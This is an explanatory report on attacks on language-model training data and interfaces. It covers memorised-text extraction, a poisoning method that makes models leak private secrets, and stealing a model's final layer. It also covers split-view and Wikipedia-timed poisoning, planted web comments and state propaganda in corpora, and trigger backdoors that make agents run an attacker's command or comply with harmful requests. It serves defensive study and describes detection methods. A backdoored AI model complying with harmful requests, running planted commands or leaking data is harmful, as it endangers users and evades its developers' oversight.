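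Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than 50% chance of reproducing each of a set of passages that together covered 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. A 50% chance over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token, so lucky guessing is very unlikely to explain the result. The models had not memorised most of the books tested nearly this extensively.

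Outsiders cannot calculate these probabilities as freely for commercial models, so in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four of them to continue a book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the same novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers had got around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%, which shows that a safeguard can block the text, though the book may still be in the model's weights. The settings differed from model to model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised.

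These tests start from a book that the researcher already owns. Private records are harder to extract, because the attacker has no copy to check the answer against and the records tend to appear only a few times in the data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues put 100 invented secrets, such as social security and credit card numbers, into the data used to train nine small and medium-sized models. Without any attack, between 0 and 15% of the secrets, depending on the model, had more than a 10% chance of coming out in one attempt, and almost none had more than a 50% chance.

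### Making a model memorise a secret

The same researchers then asked whether an attacker who contributes part of the training data could make a model reveal records in another part that the attacker has never seen. The attacker needs to know only the form of the record, such as a person's name followed by a nine-digit number.

The attacker adds decoys, which are copies of the record with random numbers in place of the secret. Training then lowers the model's loss on the real record while the attack raises it on the decoys:

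L_total = Σ L(real records) − α Σ L(decoys),

where α sets the strength of the attack. A model would normally spread its probability over many plausible numbers. The attack makes all the nearby numbers costly, so the model can reduce its loss only by storing the real one exactly. Afterwards, the attacker gives the finished model the start of the record and asks it to continue.

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker can change the training code as well as the data. The attack raised the probability that GPT-2 Small would give one target number from 0.07 to 0.92. Across all nine models (82 million to 13 billion weights), at least 99% of the secrets had a more than 50% chance of being revealed in one attempt. Average scores on ordinary tests changed by about two percentage points at most, so a developer checking only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

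The version that needs only data is more worrying, because an attacker who can edit the training code could often find an easier way to steal the data. This version adds a short string of tokens to each decoy, chosen so that ordinary training has nearly the same effect as the minus sign in the formula. Al Mamun and colleagues report that it leaked up to 86% of the secrets from language models. In one worked example, the probability of the target number rose from 0.003 to 0.44. About 100 decoys per secret worked best, and 500 or more weakened the attack.

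They also tested federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data. A hospital might join such a project because its patients' records never leave its own computers. When one participant in ten was dishonest, between 83 and 99% of the others' secrets had more than a 50% chance of leaking from most of the language models. In one case, every secret had more than a 50% chance of leaking.

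The standard protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise during training. It stopped the models from revealing the secrets directly. But the real number still had a lower loss than neighbouring numbers, so an attacker who could get the loss for many candidates could identify it. Adding enough noise to hide this difference made the models much less useful.

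The risk shown in these experiments applies mainly to fine-tuning on private records. The models were trained on the data 20 times, whereas Olmo 3's pretraining repeated even its best web pages at most seven times. To prepare the data-only version, the attacker also needed a stand-in with the same design as the target model. A stand-in is easy to obtain when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model, but much harder when a closed developer trains its own.

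### Recovering part of a model through its interface

In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an interface could reveal weights as well as text. At each step, a model summarises the text so far as a list of d numbers, h. Its last layer, a table of weights W, turns them into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W h.

The vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens, but the model computes each list of token scores from only d numbers, where d is the width of the model. Someone who collects several thousand of these lists will find that they are all combinations of the same d lists, and can count those to learn d, which many developers keep secret. The lists also reveal W, the matrix that converts the d numbers into scores, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

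OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers used this second feature to move each token in turn into the returned list. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

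One layer is not enough to run a model, and the method does not recover the layers beneath it. The researchers told the affected companies before they published. OpenAI changed its interface so that customers could no longer combine the two features in this way, and Google added defences.

A provider could go further and return no probabilities. That would also make it much harder to find secrets by comparing losses, as Al Mamun and colleagues did. But auditors need those probabilities for tests such as Ogawa and colleagues', which identify the model a product descends from.

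## How can text planted on the web end up in training data?

Most web pages never end up in a model's training data. The Olmo pipeline kept fewer than one in 25. An outsider who wants to plant text there therefore needs either a page that a dataset is sure to include or so many pages that some are kept.

### Buying a listed address

The maintainers of many captioned-image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Each developer who uses the list downloads the pictures, sometimes years later. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content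 at the same address.

The researchers checked ten such datasets in 2022. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of each dataset's images were on lapsed domains, and the oldest dataset had the highest share. By buying some of these domains for a total of $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images. In earlier experiments, that share had often been enough to corrupt an image model.

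To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their servers returned only an error message. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already tried the attack. Only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

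Text corpora are less vulnerable to this method because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. Buying a domain today cannot change an old snapshot, although it could put new text into the next one.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site. It publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead, and at the time of the study it copied the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever text an article contained when that article was copied.

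Copying English Wikipedia for a snapshot took nearly a day. The process went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could use one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could use that prediction to edit an article just before it was copied, which the researchers called frontrunning. They also found that roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these findings, they estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

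The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit. It better describes the chance that a single edit succeeds than the share of Wikipedia that someone could corrupt. An attacker targeting one article could also try again each time an edit was reverted.

Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages with less other text.

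### Hashes and delayed snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If the maintainer of an image list publishes a hash for every picture, a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this fix. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests their domains received.

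The check stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards images that someone has only resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose about 60% of the available images, which helps explain why the LAION-400M hashes are optional. The check also cannot detect images that were already poisoned when the maintainer first listed them.

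Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that they were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, including three released without hashes after the paper's first version came out. Both points are fair, since security specialists already knew about the weakness but dataset maintainers hadn't fixed it.

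For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a bad edit made at a random moment would miss the snapshot about 90% of the time (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. According to the researchers, moderators revert half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

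Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Neither fix would catch an edit that looks correct to a human moderator, and both would work worse in languages with few moderators.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplied only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest came from ordinary web pages, many of which let visitors post comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on such a page would end up in a training corpus. They assumed that the attacker cannot see the developer's data or code and does not know which pages a crawler will visit.

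They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

To get the first figure, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the real comments in their stored copies of these pages with planted question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. The program that extracted the text for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the planted pairs and discarded the rest along with menus and other boilerplate.

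Finally, they ran the pages through Dolma 3's public filters. The table follows a million crawled pages through the whole process.

| Step | Share that survives | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
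| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The filters evaluate whole pages, so good surrounding text helps a short comment pass. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. This barely helped, presumably because the outcome depends more on the page than on the comment. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

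#### How many pages an attacker would need

Graf and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor. To place n documents, an attacker must try n/p pages, where p is the probability of inclusion:

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 pages.

Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post on only about 6,300 of them. Software can post on that many, and spammers have long worked on a similar scale.

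The attack would be harder than this in practice. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, only about 23% accepted posts from visitors without an account. If those pages pass the later steps as often as the others do, an attacker limited to them would have to search roughly 820,000 pages. The sampled pages were also ones that Common Crawl had just visited, and an attacker can't be sure it will return to them.

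The largest gap in the estimate is that it doesn't account for moderation. Spam filters and human moderators on real sites would delete some planted comments before a crawler arrived. The study didn't measure how many, so 0.13% is closer to an upper estimate for this pipeline. Graf and colleagues did not post on live websites, because that could have harmed the sites and their readers. They confirmed that a planted comment shows up in the extracted text, but only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, running with default settings.

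The estimate could be too high or too low for a closed developer. OpenAI, for example, may use its own crawler, remove comments or filter more strictly than Ai2, but outsiders do not know. The estimate is most informative about developers who build on Dolma 3 or process Common Crawl in the same way. Attackers can also study those developers' filters in advance, because the filters are public.

#### Why advertisements fail

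Text placed in advertisements seems unlikely to reach training data through Common Crawl, even though anyone with a budget can place it on thousands of sites at once. The same team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. When a browser opens a page, a small program fetches the advertisement from an advertising network. Common Crawl saves the page without running such programs, so 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Nearly all the rest were fragments that the researchers couldn't classify.

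They then opened 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the programs. About three-quarters of the slots now held an advertisement, but in a separate frame whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. The finding covers advertisements that networks place automatically, but not sponsored articles, which publishers put on their sites as ordinary text.

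### Filtering and rewriting

Quality filters stop most planted comments, but only because they reject most pages. Their purpose is to find well-written text, and a false claim can be well written. Graf and colleagues suggest either deleting comments or filtering them more strictly than the main text. Deletion would be simple and would close this route wherever the software recognises the comment section, but it would also remove useful discussion, such as a reader's correction to a programming tutorial. They also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and flagging comments that have appeared since the last crawl, although this would flag honest new comments too.

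Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects planted text, researchers had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

| What the planted text contained | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
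| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a good defence against backdoors that need an exact string of characters, because a paraphrase rarely preserves that string. It does much less against ordinary false claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence and the rewriting model was not told to check facts.

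### Does organised propaganda already get in?

In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that a network of pro-Kremlin websites spreading false claims seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". The Pravda network publishes no original articles, but republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in bulk. By November 2026, it had put out more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026).

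Another Russian operation provides better evidence of intent. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describe leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor, for Wikipedia-style sites meant to influence both people and chatbots. The agency planned about 200,000 pages for Germany alone. It built at least three of the sites, but their hosting company blocked them, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026).

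#### From the crawl to the model

Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers start from. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages there in November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all of them were in a single monthly release of about two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. That is far more than the threshold of 250 documents, but the threshold comes from documents built around one trigger, and the network's articles cover many subjects.

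DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for propaganda in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening sentence of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. In the same test, the model didn't reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, a covert Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. It also didn't reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites that load their text using programs that Common Crawl doesn't run.

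The group concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. Its evidence supports this for RT, which publishes under its own name, but not for the Pravda network. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not have detected those articles.

#### State media in large corpora

The evidence is much stronger for ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for passages that matched news scripted or coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases. Commercial models could complete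 distinctive phrases from this material 3 to 10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from general web text.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found a much lower share, 0.2%, among Chinese pages in another public corpus, FineWeb-2. They counted pages on the state outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues matched the text wherever it appeared, including on sites that republished it. Much of the difference may therefore be state-written text on other sites.

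In English, state media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's pages in 2025. Their share was much larger in smaller languages, including 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. In both of these languages, nearly 60% of those state media pages came from outlets whose editorial line was controlled by governments.

The share of English state-media pages that come from government-controlled outlets also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. (These figures use the 2025 classification for every year, which counts Voice of America as controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.) Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent broadcasters that have told crawlers to stay away. The Pravda sites, by contrast, publish directories that help crawlers find every page.

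State text can end up in training data without anyone planning to influence AI. Governments wrote most of it for human readers, and Princeton SPIA (2026) quotes Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, as saying that such efforts influence language models "sometimes unintentionally". Models have memorised some of the state text in their training data, but researchers have not yet shown that a network built to target chatbots has changed a model through its training data.

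#### What tests of chatbots can show

Most of the public argument has been about a different mechanism. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a propaganda page that was never in their training data. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for counting answers that identified the claims as disinformation. In their own test of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Almost all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered.

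Later tests also point to search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian, but the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. Its questions were deliberately about subjects with little mainstream coverage, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use.

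A link cited by a chatbot shows what its search found, not what the model learned in training. The company that runs the chatbot can block a site from its searches at once, but this doesn't affect text the model has already learned.

#### Lists of banned sources

Developers can also exclude known propaganda sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They filtered Russian-language pages by topic as well, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, which leaves Russian-language coverage of them one-sided. Topic filters can discard honest writing along with propaganda, and someone has to decide which subjects to filter.

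A blocklist of websites cannot catch copies of planted text on sites it doesn't include. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained readers to label 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the results that did, because mainstream sites also carried such content. Language models that read the documents did better, but the best scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such document and flagging nothing else. Weaker models often misclassified articles about a propaganda claim as endorsing it, so a developer who used them to filter training data would delete some of the reporting that debunks these claims.

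## What can poisoned training data make a finished model do?

Text that an attacker plants in training data does no harm unless the model learns from it and keeps what it learned through post-training. Three teams have tested this by training models from scratch on data they poisoned. One taught its models to write gibberish, another to run a harmful command, and the third to prefer one company over another. The amount of poison needed and the effect of later training varied so much between these behaviours that a result for one is a poor guide to the others.

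### Gibberish from 250 documents

Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who has to poison a fixed share of that text needs more documents for a larger model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share or only a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

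A poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. To see whether a model had learned the backdoor, the team gave it 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote:

perplexity = e^L,

where L is the average loss per token. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random text a very high one. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 documents the attack failed.

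Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Although the share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model, the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

The researchers then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many fell in the same batch, perhaps because the effect depends on how many separate weight adjustments include some poison.

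Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Here the trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples among 1,000, the formula gives a success rate of 80%. With 30 among 100,000, it gives 76%. Other formulas might fit these results as well, so this one is unreliable outside the range tested. Within that range, though, a hundred times more clean data hardly helps. One dishonest contractor working for a data supplier such as Mercor could easily provide a few dozen examples.

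#### Clean training afterwards

Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoors. Pythia's language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, and the rate depended on how the team had spread the poisoned data. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

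Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. The team fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. To use this method, a defender would have to know which behaviour to train against.

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents applies to pretrained models, which few people use directly, because they did not put the models they had poisoned to produce gibberish through realistic post-training. They also name harmful actions by agents as a case that still needed testing.

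### Harmful commands from a poisoned agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. An agent is a model that acts as well as answers, for example by running commands on its user's computer. The team asked whether text planted before pretraining could make a finished agent download and run an attacker's program. With such a backdoor, the attacker can replace the program at any time without touching the model again.

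The models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion weights and were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. Post-training followed the same three steps as Olmo 3's and used only clean data. The imagined attacker could add documents to the pretraining corpus but knew nothing about the model's design or its later training.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. People at that company would type such paths themselves, so the attacker would not have to plant anything after training.

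Each model attempted about 1,000 tasks, 32 times per task. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Model size | Trigger | Tasks with at least one success in 32 tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
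| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first measure because many people use an agent many times, and the attacker may need only one success. The rate per try better reflects the risk in a single encounter. With the rare string, the backdoor must have worked fairly often on a few tasks and almost never on the rest. If every task had carried the same 1.8% risk per try, about 44% would have produced at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

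The ordinary-text trigger worked just as well with file paths that appeared nowhere in the poisoned training data, so the model had learned the general pattern. In a sample of harmful commands from these runs, 98.5% would have worked as written, according to a language model used as a judge.

#### Why post-training did not remove it

In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor succeeded at least once on an average of 30.2% of tasks straight after pretraining, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives its tasks, and the backdoor worked more reliably once fine-tuning had taught it that format.

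The poison's effect depended heavily on its style. Some of the planted documents imitated conversations with an agent, while others mentioned the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose. After all the training, the attack using imitation conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks with the ordinary-text trigger and on none with the rare string. The figures in the table come from the prose documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches the model the link as a fact, which nothing in clean post-training corrects. A filter that looks for chat transcripts in web data would remove the imitation conversations but miss the more effective prose documents.

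#### Ordinary tests showed nothing

Capability tests alone would not have revealed the poisoning in the 4-billion-parameter models. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. At the end of training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command slightly more often than the clean model (67.2% against 64.6%) and got the whole command right slightly less often (11.5% against 11.9%). On a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks, they never produced the harmful command after post-training. On the rare-string tasks without the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers.

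### Does the 250-document result apply to harmful actions?

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many. They also trained models with less poison, but only once for each setting.

| Poison tokens | Documents | Model and trigger | Tasks with at least one success in 32 tries |
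|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 500,000 | 4 billion, rare string | 20.0% (in the same series of runs) |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 4 billion, rare string | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 2,500 | 4 billion, rare string | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 250 | Five runs, all three sizes and both triggers | 0.0% in every run |

The run with 2,500 documents is the closest match to Souly and colleagues' 250 in total amount of text. Its documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain only about an eighth as much text. The five failures at 250 documents are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

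At 500,000 tokens, the gibberish backdoor worked reliably, but the one for the harmful command rarely worked. With the trigger, the model produced the command on 14 of 1,000 tasks (1.4%) and in 0.07% of tries. The effect was probably real, because the model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger, and a clean model never produced it at all. But the model with twenty times as much poison produced the command slightly less often, so the exact figure means little.

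Another comparison shows how large the chance variation can be. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in its training data reached 20.8% with the rare string, while three models of the same size with 500,000 reached between 0.3% and 9.4%. The first model trained on a smaller corpus, which may explain part of the difference.

Hu and colleagues say the backdoor persists at 2,500 documents, which is true when the trigger is the rare string. They did not test the more dangerous ordinary-text trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model at any level between 250 documents and the full 0.1%. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents with that trigger produced no successful attacks at the end of training.

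The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to harmful actions, at least in models of this size. An attacker who wanted a command to run reliably would need more poison, but nobody has established whether that means one million tokens or a hundred million. The amount greatly affects whether the attack is practical. At the inclusion rate estimated for planted comments, an attacker who needed 500,000 documents would have to try more than 370 million pages, compared with 186,000 pages for 250 documents. If this behaviour depends on the poison's share of the corpus rather than its amount, poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's main training mix would take 5.9 billion tokens.

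The attack could do harm even at a low success rate. If agents encountered the trigger a million times, a rate of 0.07% would mean about 700 successful attacks.

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as the three they tested, because attack success rose with model size. But the largest of the three is far smaller than a leading commercial model. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of 72 papers on language models and security, warns against applying conclusions from one model size to another without testing them, and reports this mistake in more than a fifth of the papers.

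### Preferences without a trigger

Graf and colleagues, who made that estimate for planted comments, also tested how such comments affect a model. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on Dolma 3 web text, with about 40 tokens per weight.

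A test compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to each score.

| Model size | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.001% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.1% poison |
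|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest dose, 0.001%, shifted larger models more, but they also trained on more text, so that rate gave them more poisoned tokens. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens at that rate and shifted by 11.1 points. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points after training on a similar number, 260,000, at a rate of 0.01%. The effects were about the same even though the larger model trained on eleven times as much clean text, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data.

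Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the shift. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Poisoned text without labels such as "Q" and "A" blends in best with other web text, but it left no measurable preference in the largest model after fine-tuning.

The small shifts that remain may be partly noise, since the team had only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. Without noise, it is hard to explain why a hundred times more poison left a smaller shift in the 709-million-parameter model after fine-tuning. The experiment may also overstate the effect of real comments, because the training data repeated the same 40 texts many times, and a developer who deletes repeated passages might remove some of them. Still, a company might care if its rival gained two percentage points in a popular assistant's answers, even though no single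 user would notice.

### Are larger models easier or harder to poison?

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning, but Graf and colleagues found that they kept less of the planted behaviour. The findings are compatible because the teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently.

A preference between car makers shows up in answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can easily disturb it because such training changes how a model answers questions in general. A command that depends on a trigger is better protected, because the clean post-training data contains no examples that would penalise it. Fine-tuning also brought out Hu and colleagues' backdoor by teaching the chat format, whereas the preferences were already visible in Graf and colleagues' pretrained models, so fine-tuning could only weaken them. This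 explanation is plausible, but neither team tested the other's behaviour in its own models.

The teams also gave their models different amounts of text. Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for every size, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at 40. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a reason to think this matters. They corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

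Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

If the damage depended smoothly on the amount of poison, the exponent a would normally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and both C and a changed with the size of the model and how long it had trained. Two teams could therefore rank the same model sizes differently just because they stopped training at different points.

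Halder and colleagues studied the general loss of quality caused by larger doses of poison than an attacker would use for a backdoor. Their result does not explain the difference between the other two teams' findings, but it is a good reason not to treat vulnerability as depending on size alone. Those two teams also tested model sizes that hardly overlap. Graf and colleagues' largest model has 1.3 billion weights, and the steepest rise in Hu and colleagues' results came above 0.6 billion.

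### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners are unsuited to finding a backdoor in a model's weights because they look for harmful code in its files. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers.

#### Reconstructing the trigger

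Microsoft's scanner uses memorisation to narrow the search for triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so an auditor can sometimes get a model to repeat them. The scanner collects this text, looks for strings that recur and tests each one as a possible trigger. According to The Hacker News (2026), when a trigger is real, the model's attention (the mechanism by which it relates tokens to one another) concentrates on the trigger in isolation, and the model's output becomes far less random.

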